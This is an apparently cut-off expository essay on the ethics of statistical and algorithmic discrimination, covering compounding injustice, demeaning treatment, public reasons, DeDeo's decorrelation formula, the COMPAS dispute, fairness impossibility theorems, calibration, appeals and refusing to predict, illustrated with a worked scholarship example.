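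In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen also offers a different explanation of Hellman's examples. He thinks people have a duty not to further harm those who are already unjustly worse off. This duty can apply when the duty not to compound injustice does not. For example, if Darnell's low income is due to bad luck but he is unjustly worse off because the police assaulted him, refusing him a loan because of his income harms a victim of injustice without compounding the assault. Eidelson would go further and give some priority to anyone who is badly off through no fault of their own. Hellman is open to a similar extension. She allows that it may be wrong for a parole board to hold it against Brett that his father and brother are in prison, even if no injustice caused this misfortune.

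These alternatives avoid the difficulty of tracing each disadvantage to its cause. But they apply to all badly-off people, so they do not explain why a lender should worry about race or sex in particular. Eidelson's own explanation relies on the harm that inequality between such groups does to society.

### Demeaning treatment

Another argument depends on a decision's message rather than its history. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman asks readers to imagine a school principal who divides pupils between two sides of a room by the first letter of their surnames. This is harmless, but seating Black pupils on one side and white pupils on the other is not, even if the seats are equally good.

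Her argument assumes that all people have equal moral worth. Because of a society's history and customs, some distinctions express the view that certain people are worth less. When someone with power or status draws such a distinction, it demeans those people, which is wrong even if the decision-maker does not intend the message and the people concerned do not feel insulted. Accuracy does not excuse the distinction either, because a true statistic about a group can still be part of a practice that demeans its members.

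Automated systems can send such messages without anyone writing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Sweeney's finding that online searches for typically Black first names were 25% more likely than searches for typically white ones to return a result related to an arrest record. Someone who looks up a job applicant may see a hint of a criminal past before reading anything the applicant wrote.

Eidelson suspects that the argument about compounding gets some of its appeal from this one. He imagines a wealthy woman who has recently emigrated from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about Black candidates' qualifications that is true because of past injustice. The decision does not compound any earlier wrong against her, but it seems as objectionable as Hellman's cases. Eidelson attributes this to the employer appearing comfortable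 with the injustice and willing to profit from it. He adds that this impression may be mistaken, since an insurer can condemn domestic abuse and still recognise that it affects life expectancy.

The main objection is that what a decision expresses depends on convention. A bank could refuse the same loans in two countries but demean people only in the one with a history of redlining, even though refused borrowers lose just as much in the other. Hellman can accept this, because what counts as an insult also varies from place to place, and insults are still wrong. A harder problem is that borrowers may never learn why a model rejected them. If neither they nor anyone else can see which distinction the bank drew, it is unclear what the decision expresses and to whom.

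Two related accounts rely less on messages. *Discrimination and Disrespect* (Eidelson, 2015) argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it manifests disrespect for someone's standing as a person. This account covers secret decisions, but a trained model has no attitudes, so critics would have to find the disrespect in the people who built or bought it. The philosopher Sophia Moreau discusses Hellman's view in *Faces of Inequality* and develops a wider account of subordination. On her account, institutions can keep a group in an inferior position by arranging everything around other people's needs, whatever message this sends.

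### Reasons that citizens can debate

DeDeo starts from the relationship between citizens and the institutions that govern them. When a committee denies someone a scholarship or the police stop someone in the street, the public can ask why and argue about the answer. He says explanations people can read are the "bread and butter" of such debates.

1. When a public body rewards or burdens people, citizens should be able to debate whether its reasons were good.
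2. Whether a reason is good often depends on causes, such as why a characteristic goes together with the outcome and how the person came to have it.
3. A correlation by itself does not reveal these causes.
4. A public body that acts on a bare correlation therefore gives citizens no adequate reason to debate.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows why the second premise is plausible. A bank's records include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted, so its model gives a low score to the next Jamila who applies. The correlation may be a coincidence, in which case the bank has made an error and should correct it, or the name may be a sign of race, which is a different problem. Someone who knows only that the name correlates with default cannot tell which complaint Jamila should make.

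DeDeo's demand is procedural. A city could meet it by explaining exactly why it denies scholarships to people from poor districts, even if the policy were unjust. Citizens would then have to argue successfully against the policy.

One objection is that people reasonably rely on unexplained correlations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. But a controlled trial can show that a drug causes an improvement even when nobody knows the mechanism, while a correlation in old records can't. Patients also take aspirin for their own benefit and can refuse it, whereas a rejected borrower bears a burden for the bank's benefit.

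Critics also point out that human minds are opaque. A loan officer may give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and it could be unfair to expect more of a model. DeDeo's argument still holds if the institution needs to offer a public reason that others can test, rather than reveal what the decision-maker was thinking. Others can check an official's stated reason against the official's other decisions. An institution could allow similar checks on a model by publishing the criteria and showing why they are relevant, though this is difficult for a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

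It is less clear how far the argument applies to private companies. DeDeo is mainly concerned with public policy, although he also discusses mortgages. Borrowers have their own reasons for wanting explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Vredenburgh's view that people need to know how institutions make decisions so that they can plan their lives and correct mistakes. Creel and Hellman think one arbitrary refusal may not matter morally, but that it does if every lender uses the same model and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. A private decision then affects her much as a public rule would.

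### Comparing the arguments on the same cases

The table gives the most natural verdict of each argument on the four cases.

| Case | Individual treatment | Compounding injustice | Demeaning treatment | Public reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers pay more | Wrong if the insurer ignores a driver's available record | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong, because inexperience helps to explain the risk |
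| Women pay less for car insurance | Wrong if the insurer ignores a driver's available record | Probably not wrong | Probably not wrong | Doubtful if the insurer can cite only the correlation |
| Loan refused because of neighbourhood | Wrong if the bank ignores the applicant's own finances | A reason against, if injustice shaped the neighbourhood | Plausibly wrong where people associate it with redlining | Wrong if the bank can cite only the correlation |
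| Pregnancy tests only for women | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

All four arguments count against the loan refusal, but they support different remedies. Suppose the bank stops using neighbourhoods and instead considers how regularly each applicant has paid rent. Rent history reflects the applicant's own conduct, has no association with redlining and is easy to explain. But Hellman thinks discrimination may also have made it harder for people to pay rent on time. Her argument implies that the bank may still be compounding injustice, and that it would have to accept some applicants with worse records to avoid this.

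Car insurance is the most difficult case. Men pay more when insurers charge women less, but it is hard to identify an injustice against men that makes them worse drivers, or to see the higher price as a sign of their inferior status. How far and how fast men drive may also explain the difference, in which case an insurer could measure mileage and speed directly, as it should on Eidelson's argument. None of this clearly supports a complete ban on sex-based premiums, such as the European Union's.

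All four arguments omit a better defence of a ban. Almost everyone who pays more as a young driver pays less later, so charging by age treats people similarly over their whole lives, but most men who pay more because of their sex never get a turn to pay less. This does not make every sex-based price wrong, but it explains why many people accept age-based insurance prices and object to sex-based ones, although neither age nor sex is a choice.

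The pregnancy case is easy partly because of biology. DeDeo exempts it from his demand for equal outcomes because men cannot become pregnant, which makes the difference a certainty rather than a strong tendency. A clinic may not be able to get that certainty from its records, since some transgender men can become pregnant and might be recorded as male. The clinic could deal with this by offering a test to anyone who might need one.

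A fact's biological basis would not justify every use of it. *Statistical Discrimination* (Lever, 2016) mentions an employer who refuses to hire women of childbearing age because they are likely to take maternity leave. This use of the statistic denies women a job rather than offering them a test. Injustice may also have contributed to the statistic. In the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), Lippert-Rasmussen supposes that social pressure unjustly leads women to take longer parental leave than men. An employer who prefers men for that reason would compound the injustice, even though pregnancy itself is not an injustice.

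### Whether the belief or the action is wrong

The objections so far concern what institutions do with accurate predictions, but some philosophers think the belief itself can be at fault. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* divides the usual defence of racial profiling into three steps: a statistic about observed people, an inference to people not yet observed, and a moral principle that links the inference to a policy. The arguments about compounding injustice and demeaning treatment mainly challenge the moral principle, while a view known as moral encroachment challenges the inference.

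The standard example comes from 1995. Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* (2022) recounts that the historian John Hope Franklin held a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington, D.C., the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. He was one of the club's first Black members. A woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. If, say, 49 of the 50 Black men in the building that night worked there, her evidence would have made it 98% likely that he did too, and people form many ordinary beliefs on weaker evidence.

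Moral encroachment is the view that a belief needs more evidence when being wrong would be morally worse. Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong someone, so the historian could have had a complaint even if the woman had kept her assumption to herself. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger distinguishes judging that something is likely from accepting it, which means treating the question as closed. When many people accept the same generalisation, their mistakes repeatedly burden the same group, so the woman could be 98% confident that the historian was an attendant and still have no right to accept it. Sarah Moss extends the view to probabilities, arguing that even the opinion that he was probably an attendant can fall short of knowledge if the woman did not seriously consider that he might be an exception.

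Opponents reply that only evidence can justify a belief and that moral harm is relevant to actions. The woman could have thought it very likely that the historian worked there and still asked him politely whether he did. Her mistake may also have been ordinary carelessness, since she could have noticed that the club's attendants wore uniforms and he did not. Defenders can remove the uniforms from the story and ask whether her assumption still seems wrong. Many people think it does, but it is hard to tell whether they are reacting to the belief or to the order she gave.

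Automated decisions can separate action from belief. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 62% chance of repaying, and the bank's software refuses everyone below 70%. No employee has heard of her, so none holds a belief about her. If she could be wronged only by a belief, nobody has wronged her, although a loan officer who refused her on the same evidence might have. That is hard to accept, because she loses the loan for the same reason in both cases. At least some of the wrong must lie in the action or in the policy behind it.

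Bolinger's version is the easiest to adapt to automated decisions. A system with a threshold treats everyone below it as a bad risk without further inquiry, whether or not anyone believes anything about them. Moss's version also suits scores, because they are probabilities, but it still requires someone to hold the opinion.

Hellman's argument about compounding also faces a difficulty when nobody holds the relevant belief, because it requires the bank to take an injustice or its effects as a reason. The employer who rejected Aliyah chose to look at skills, but if a model selects neighbourhood from hundreds of possible inputs, perhaps nobody chose it. Hellman could hold the bank responsible for adopting the model, especially once the bank has learned what the model relies on. The demand for public reasons avoids this difficulty, since citizens can ask a bank or a public agency to justify its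 policy without knowing what any employee thought.

The two views also lead to different remedies. If the belief itself wrongs the person, the institution should gather more evidence or not make the prediction. If only the action does, the institution may keep an accurate estimate, including an estimate of how outcomes differ between groups, and limit its use. DeDeo's proposal depends on the second view, because it uses such estimates to adjust decisions.

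## Putting an ethical commitment first

An institution that keeps accurate estimates but limits their use still has to decide how firm the limits are. DeDeo's fifth premise makes equality between groups a constraint, so no number of extra graduates can outweigh it.

### Constraints and weights

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person could aim to minimise the total number of rights violations, or could treat rights as "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Nozick imagined that a crime has enraged a mob, and an official could stop its rampage by punishing someone he knows to be innocent. This would violate one person's rights but protect those of many others, so an official who only wants to minimise violations should do it. An official who treats rights as side constraints should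 not, because the constraints apply to his own actions and not to the total.

DeDeo compares the losses from his proposal to those that courts accept under the presumption of innocence, which lets some guilty people go free. That presumption is partly a weight and partly a constraint. The weight appears in the jurist William Blackstone's statement that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that took this ratio literally would convict whenever the probability of guilt was above 10/11, or about 91%, and would accept weaker evidence if crime became more harmful. The constraint is the rule against punishing someone the court knows to be innocent, which applies however large the benefit of breaking it.

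An institution can set ethical limits and still weigh the options that meet them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes that institutions first exclude any use of AI that fails a minimum condition based on people's rights, and then weigh the remaining options.

In the scholarship town, a college that must give each group the same number of awards picks the best 250 applicants from each. In group A, it randomly chooses 250 of the 300 applicants with high grades. In group B, it takes all 200 applicants with high grades and 50 with lower grades. It can expect 175 graduates from group A and 160 from group B. The total of 335 is 15 fewer than it could expect using grades alone and 60 more than it could expect from a lottery.

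A planner with no constraint might instead dislike inequality, and count each award of difference between the groups as a loss of 0.2 graduates. Moving one scholarship from group A to group B narrows the difference by two awards, which the planner values at 0.4 graduates. The move reduces the expected number of graduates by only 0.3, because it replaces a 70% chance of graduating with a 40% chance. The planner therefore keeps moving scholarships until the awards are equal, just as the constrained college does.

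Their choices differ if only 10% of students with lower grades graduate. Each move then reduces the number of graduates by 0.6, and the planner goes back to 300 and 200.

| | 300 and 200 awards | 250 and 250 awards |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, if 40% of lower-grade students graduate | 350 | 335 |
| The same after the planner's deduction for inequality | 330 | 335 |
| Graduates, if 10% of lower-grade students graduate | 350 | 320 |
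| The same after the planner's deduction for inequality | 330 | 320 |

The college under the constraint still gives 250 awards to each group, and loses 30 graduates by doing so.

A constraint differs from a very heavy weight on equality, though a critic could equate them because they would lead to the same awards in this town. Moving an award between groups loses at most one graduate, so a planner who counted each award of difference as worse than losing half a graduate would always equalise. The two differ if a donor promises to persuade ten other colleges to adopt equal awards in return for this college favouring group A for one year. Someone who wants as little inequality as possible should accept, however heavily they weigh it. The constrained college has to refuse, which can seem perverse. Nozick left open whether side constraints give way when the alternative is a catastrophe.

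DeDeo's proposal has the form of a side constraint but lacks Nozick's justification for one. Nozick's constraints protect individuals from being sacrificed for other people's benefit, and he rejected principles that require a society's goods to follow a fixed pattern. Equal awards are such a pattern. The 50 applicants from group A who lose their scholarships might even say that the college is sacrificing them. Making equal awards a constraint therefore requires an argument about groups, and the arguments about wrongful predictions give uneven support. Hellman presents the duty not to compound injustice as a reason that others can outweigh, so it supports giving equal awards some weight, rather than making them a constraint. A ban on demeaning people is easier to understand as a constraint, but it might not require equal numbers.

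### DeDeo's formula

DeDeo gives his condition a mathematical form. Let s be the outcome, such as graduating, w the protected characteristic and u everything else the institution knows about a person. He looks for an adjusted distribution, Pr_X, in which the outcome is independent of the protected characteristic:

Σᵤ Pr_X(s, u, w) = Pr(s) × Pr(w).

Many distributions satisfy this, including one that gives everybody the same score. DeDeo chooses the one closest to the original according to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

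Σ Pr_X(s, u, w) × log[Pr_X(s, u, w) / Pr(s, u, w)],

where the sum covers every combination of s, u and w. The smaller the divergence, the more data someone would need to tell the two distributions apart.

The condition fixes the total probability for each pair of outcome and group, but not how that total divides among people with different features. DeDeo minimises the divergence with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for optimising under conditions. The result is that all the original probabilities for a given pair must change by the same factor. They originally add up to Pr(s | w) × Pr(w) and have to add up to Pr(s) × Pr(w), so the factor is Pr(s) / Pr(s | w). This gives

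Pr_X(s, u, w) = Pr(s, u, w) × Pr(s) / Pr(s | w).

If an outcome is less common in a group than in the whole population, the formula raises the probability of that outcome for everyone in the group by the same proportion.

DeDeo does not apply the formula to numbers, so the following calculation for the scholarship town is not his. Overall, 55% of applicants graduate, and the rate is 58% in group A and 52% in group B. For an applicant from group A with high grades, the 70% chance of graduating becomes 0.70 × 0.55/0.58 = 0.664. The 30% chance of not graduating becomes 0.30 × 0.45/0.42 = 0.321. The two results do not add up to one, so the college divides the first by their sum, which gives a corrected score of 67%.

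| Applicants | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high grades | 70% | 67% |
| Group A, lower grades | 40% | 37% |
| Group B, high grades | 70% | 72% |
| Group B, lower grades | 40% | 43% |

If the college ranks everyone by corrected score, it first takes the 200 applicants from group B with high grades and then the 300 from group A with high grades, so group A still gets 300 awards and group B 200. The correction moved each score by about three percentage points, but the scores for high and lower grades are 30 points apart, so nobody with lower grades overtook anybody with high grades.

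The corrected scores do nearly equalise the awards if the college uses them as odds in a weighted lottery. Group A can then expect 251 scholarships and group B 249. A small gap remains because the formula slightly changes how common high grades are in each group. Under the lottery, though, only about 295 of the 500 holders would graduate, compared with 335 when the college picks the best 250 from each group.

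DeDeo's goal concerns decisions, so a college that ranks its applicants must apply the condition to the awards themselves, and correcting the scores is not enough.

Putting an ethical commitment first exposes the conflict between the two groups' claims. A rejected applicant from group A with high grades can point to an applicant from group B who had lower grades and won a scholarship. The college treated the two differently because of their groups, which is direct discrimination as most people understand it. If the groups were races, measures such as California's Proposition 209 would forbid a public college from doing this. Defenders of equal awards have to argue that equality between the groups matters more here than treating people with the same grades alike.

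### The dispute over COMPAS

The college could also require kinds of equality other than equal awards. When it selects by grades alone, 70% of the chosen students in each group graduate, so a scholarship is equally good evidence of future success in both. But applicants who would graduate are much more likely to miss out if they are in group B. The college passes over those with lower grades, who make up 80 of the 290 future graduates in group A (28%) and 120 of the 260 in group B (46%).

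The argument over COMPAS had the same structure. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched the scores to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, which in practice meant a new offence within two years that led to a jail booking.

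| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Had a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Had a low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied on the second row, where the groups are similar, while ProPublica relied on the last two. A disparity remains if only high scores count as predictions of reoffending, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have a high score.

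*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the reporters built their two-year dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the second row of the table, but it barely changed the last two rows, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the rows pull apart. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom it misses. These four numbers always satisfy

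FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their FPRs must differ. Suppose a tool had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% for both races, roughly the figures for all the defendants together. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, it would wrongly flag about 42% of Black non-reoffenders and 26% of white ones. Its developers could remove this gap only by accepting a gap in PPV or FNR.

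Chouldechova also works out how the gap in false positive rates affects sentences. If judges add the same extra time for everyone above the threshold, the average difference in sentence between Black and white people who would not reoffend is that extra time multiplied by the gap. On ProPublica's figures, if a medium or high score added a year, Black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more on average than white non-reoffenders.

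### The incompatibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will show the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- People who will not show the outcome have the same average score in each group.

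All three can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

The reason is fairly simple. Call the average score of people who show the outcome y and the average score of the others x, and suppose both are the same in each group. Calibrated scores must average out to the group's base rate p, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y).

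If y is below 1, this means that p / (1 − p) equals x / (1 − y), which is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. Otherwise y is 1 and x is 0, and the predictions are perfect. In the scholarship town, where scores based on grades are calibrated, future graduates have an average score of 62% in group A and 56% in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions cannot all hold, even approximately, unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates would not avoid it. The theorem does not settle which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation.

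Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object to calling this the impossibility of fairness. The theorem rules out a perfect balance of three statistics, but people could still find a fair way to treat defendants. Green and Hu worry that talk of impossibility encourages people to give up and treat every choice as equally legitimate. In their view, the results show that there are "no easy answers", but there may still be right ones.

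The college's options illustrate the choice that remains.

| Rule | Awards to A and B | Graduates | Chosen students who graduate, A and B | Future graduates passed over, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grades | 300 and 200 | 350 | 70% and 70% | 28% and 46% |
| Equal awards | 250 and 250 | 335 | 70% and 64% | 40% and 38% |
| Same share of future graduates passed over | 253 and 247 | 336 | 70% and 64% | 39% and 39% |
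| Lottery | 250 and 250 | 275 | 58% and 52% | 50% and 50% |

Equal awards and equal treatment of future graduates require almost the same selection here because the base rates, 58% and 52%, are close. Neither rule preserves the equality in the fourth column.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, set out the moral assumptions behind such rules. Requiring equal selection rates presupposes that the groups deserve the benefit equally on average, whatever their members would go on to do. Requiring equal error rates presupposes that people with the same true outcome deserve the benefit equally. The first assumption is plausible if the scholarships are meant to make up for group B's worse schools, while the second is more plausible if they reward finishing a degree.

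The assumptions also depend on what the institution is handing out. A scholarship benefits nearly everyone who gets one, but Weerts and colleagues point out that a loan harms a borrower who cannot repay it. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions but finds them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

### Hedden's defence of calibration

The college's choice would be easier if only one of the competing standards mattered for fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examines eleven standards and concludes that only calibration within groups could be necessary for a prediction to be fair.

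He imagines people in two rooms who each hold a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm that predicts whose coin will land heads. In a simplified version, each room holds 20 people. In room A, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. In room B, half land heads 60% of the time and half 40% of the time. The algorithm reads each coin's bias correctly and predicts heads for any coin whose chance of heads is above 50%.

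About ten coins in each room will land heads, so the base rates are equal. Of the ten people in each room whose coins land tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for one in room A and four in room B. Yet it used the best possible evidence about every coin and did not take the rooms into account. It seems odd to call this unfair to the people in room B, so Hedden infers that a fair prediction need not have equal error rates.

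Calibration passes this test. Hedden thinks this is because, without calibration, the same score is stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another. This was true of men and women in Broward County.

The philosopher Robert Long reaches a related conclusion in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long thinks institutions should instead value the risk and cost of errors equally for each group. On this view, if a wrongful detention does more damage to people in one group, the threshold for detaining them should be higher.

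Some critics of Hedden's argument deny that a case about coins applies to race or sex. According to one reply, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the example does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use, and the standards he rejects might still be necessary for some of them. Others describe forms of unfairness. Lazar and Stone, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonable cost to others. Grant describes an "evidentiary" unfairness. People in poor neighbourhoods who would repay a loan have trouble showing it, because disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict repayment.

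Other critics doubt that calibration is necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not ordinarily consider a hiring process unfairly biased just because it is not calibrated, and sees no reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case where a lack of calibration is unfair and one where it is not, depending on how the scores affect people's interests. A weaker requirement may also be enough. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define one called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equal error rates when base rates differ.

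The coin example shows that unequal error rates alone do not prove a prediction unfair, but it is less informative about COMPAS. The coins' biases are known exactly and are not a product of past discrimination, while COMPAS uses limited information about people whose records may reflect it. Hedden himself allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness.

Hedden also limits his claim to predictions and says that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. This is compatible with DeDeo's fifth premise but counts against DeDeo's formula. Applicants from group B with high grades have a corrected score of 72%, but 70% of them graduate. The corrected scores are therefore no longer calibrated, which may make them unfair on Hedden's view. A college can avoid this problem by keeping its original scores and equalising the awards.

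### Measures as evidence

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, contends that both sides misunderstand what the statistical standards are for. Developers use them to check finished systems and to restrict the training of new ones. Using a standard as a check assumes that a fair system must meet it, while using it to restrict training assumes that a system that meets it is fair. Fleisher argues that both assumptions have counterexamples. In his view, meeting or failing a standard is only evidence about fairness, and its strength depends on the system and what people know about its setting.

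Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly says that nobody should ever treat such measures as constraints. Weerts and colleagues argue that a good measure can stop being good once developers optimise for it, and that enforcing one can harm the people it is meant to protect.

DeDeo's suggestion that agencies compare their predictions with a completely decorrelated version fits this view, because the comparison uses equality as a diagnostic. His fifth premise is harder to reconcile with the view. A college could answer that it adopted equal awards for one programme, in a town where group B had worse schools, and does not regard them as the definition of fairness. It would not defend them for organ transplants. This answers Fleisher's worry about definitions, but the college must then justify the constraint again wherever it wants to use it.

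### Constraints on inputs, outcomes and errors

A constraint on inputs, such as a ban on using group membership, is easy to state and to check. It also makes constraints on outcomes harder to meet, though less than one might expect. A college that cannot ask about group membership can still give each group 250 scholarships on average if it favours people from the south of the town. It would give 290 scholarships in the south, 70 of them to applicants with lower grades, and 210 in the north. This would produce 329 graduates, six fewer than if the college used group membership directly. On the intentional account of proxies, though, the college is using address as a proxy for group membership, so someone who objects to choosing people by group may object to this as well.

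Outsiders can verify a constraint on outcomes immediately, because they only have to count awards. Many people reject it as a general standard because even a perfect predictor would violate it. If the college had unlimited scholarships and knew exactly who would graduate, it would give 290 to group A and 260 to group B, and it is hard to see how that would be unfair to anyone.

A constraint on errors avoids this objection, but it requires the institution to know the true outcomes, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The outcomes it does record may also be biased. Weerts and colleagues mention clerks who are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so that women appear to pay late more often. A model with equal error rates on those records would carry the clerks' bias into its decisions.

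### A right of appeal

All these constraints concern statistics about whole groups. An institution could instead promise each person certain procedures, such as an explanation and a chance to have someone reconsider the decision. O'Reilly's *The problem with building a “fair” system* compares two ways to share a cake between children. A parent can measure the cake ever more precisely, or one child can cut and the other choose. The second method builds fairness into the process. The article argues that a right of appeal does something similar, so the algorithm does not have to be perfect if everyone can appeal.

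The comparison is imperfect, as the article admits, because the appeal itself may be unfair. People also differ in their ability to use a formal right. Someone with money and free time can hire a lawyer or spend hours on the phone, while others have to accept a wrong decision.

Narayanan thinks the lack of such protections explains many of the worst cases, particularly when governments use automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data. One such case led the Dutch cabinet to resign in 2021. He also observes that institutions have been more willing to correct statistical disparities than to offer meaningful appeals. Appeals require staff, and institutions often automate decisions to save on staff. An institution that merely weighed the benefits of appeals against their cost would be tempted to cut them whenever money was short, which is a good reason to make appeals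 a constraint.

An appeal works best against a factual error, such as a wrong address or a criminal record that belongs to someone else. It does little for the 120 future graduates in group B whom the college passes over when it selects by grades. Their records are correct, their 40% scores are accurate for people with those grades, and none of them can prove in advance that they will graduate. A right of appeal therefore cannot replace a decision about how to divide the awards. An appeal also needs someone with the authority and time to change the result, but Narayanan reports that vendors often promise full automation and then, when errors arise, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

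### Refusing to predict

The strictest constraint bars an institution from basing decisions on predictions at all. Narayanan asks what people would have thought of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. The tool would still have helped officials detain people for crimes they had not committed. Critics argue that the state should respect people as responsible agents who can choose not to offend. If that is right, adjusting error rates cannot make the detention fair. Narayanan does not endorse the argument, but says that the focus on disparities has drawn attention away from it.

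Green and Hu raise a related concern about sentencing. Judges are supposed to consider deterrence, rehabilitation, just punishment and the risk of another crime. Of these, only the risk of another crime gets a precise score, so a risk tool may lead judges to give it more weight than legislatures intended.

People can also object to prediction without appealing to an ethical constraint. Stevenson and Mayson, whose study Narayanan describes, asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so bad that detention would be justified only for people who posed an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify such people. This argument weighs harms against benefits, so it would no longer hold if a tool were accurate enough, whereas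 the argument about responsible agents applies however accurate the tool becomes.

In other settings the prediction may be worthless. Journalists tested a German system that scored job applicants from videos, and found that digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses to the same video greatly raised its score. Even if a hiring tool like this selected equal shares of men and women, employers would have no reason to use it. Narayanan adds that making applicants perform for a machine demeans them.

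An institution that refuses to predict needs another way to decide. It can offer the benefit to everyone, hold a lottery, as the Dutch student-grant agency did with its checks, or use a simple rule such as first come, first served. Narayanan cites research by Perdomo showing that spending money on more places sometimes does more good than spending it on better predictions. This is unlikely in the scholarship town, because the college already has everyone's grades. A lottery would produce 350 graduates only if the money saved by not predicting paid for about 137 more scholarships.

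### Whether values can come before policies

DeDeo's proposal assumes that people can settle their commitments before they see what the model recommends. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that public administrators do not and could not work this way. People may value both liberty and security, but they cannot say how much of one they would give up for the other until they face a particular choice. Officials therefore compare specific policies and discover their priorities by choosing among them. If Lindblom is right, a college that committed itself to equal awards in the abstract would not yet know what trade-offs it had accepted.

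The argument is persuasive about weights, because an exchange rate means little without examples. It is less persuasive against prohibitions, since a court can refuse to punish people it knows are innocent without calculating how many crimes their punishment would deter. Equal awards fall somewhere in between, because few people would think them so obviously right that the number of lost graduates wouldn't matter in deciding whether to adopt them.

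Automated systems also make it harder to leave values unstated. Someone has to tell the software what to optimise, and if the institution has not decided, the developers may choose whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan says this has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms now put saving the most lives or years of life ahead of other moral considerations, and that the public has barely noticed or debated the change.

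Narayanan suggests discussing values while building and testing a model, so that people can see what each goal would mean in practice. DeDeo's proposal can accommodate this if "first" describes priority rather than timing. The college could calculate the results of several rules, debate them publicly and then commit itself to equal awards. It would know that the commitment means 15 fewer graduates at present and might mean 30 fewer if students with lower grades did worse. After that, a bad year would not by itself be a reason to return to 300 and 200. The college could still reconsider the rule openly, but the people running the model could not abandon it each time the model predicted a larger loss of graduates.

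## The cost in the short run

The scholarship college gives up 15 graduates when it commits to equal awards. This is a short-run cost because it covers only the current applicants and leaves out any later effect on the town. DeDeo accepts that his proposal has costs of this kind but does not estimate them. Other researchers have estimated them for real institutions, with results ranging from almost nothing to a 9% rise in violent crime.

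### What is lost and who bears it

A constraint can reduce accuracy, income or safety, and these losses need not be proportional. A lender whose model ranks applicants slightly less accurately may lose a lot of money if the mistakes involve large loans, and hardly any if they involve small ones.

Even a single loss can look large or small. The table describes the college's loss in four ways.

| What the college counts | Best rule | Equal awards | Change |
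|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scholarship holders who graduate | 70% | 67% | Down 3 percentage points |
| Scholarship holders who graduate | 350 | 335 | Down 4% |
| Scholarship holders who do not graduate | 150 | 165 | Up 10% |
| Extra graduates compared with a lottery | 75 | 60 | Down 20% |

The baseline in every row is selection by grades alone, the college's best rule. A college that currently holds a lottery would gain 60 graduates by switching to grades with equal awards. A constrained rule can therefore do worse than the best possible rule and still leave an institution better off than it is now.

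Constraints also leave particular people worse off, such as the 50 applicants from group A who lose their scholarships. If a court releases more dangerous defendants, their victims are harmed. Sometimes a constraint hurts the people it was supposed to help. For example, leaving race out of medical risk scores can mean poorer treatment for patients in every group, according to *Designing equitable algorithms*.

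### Why a constraint cannot raise the optimum

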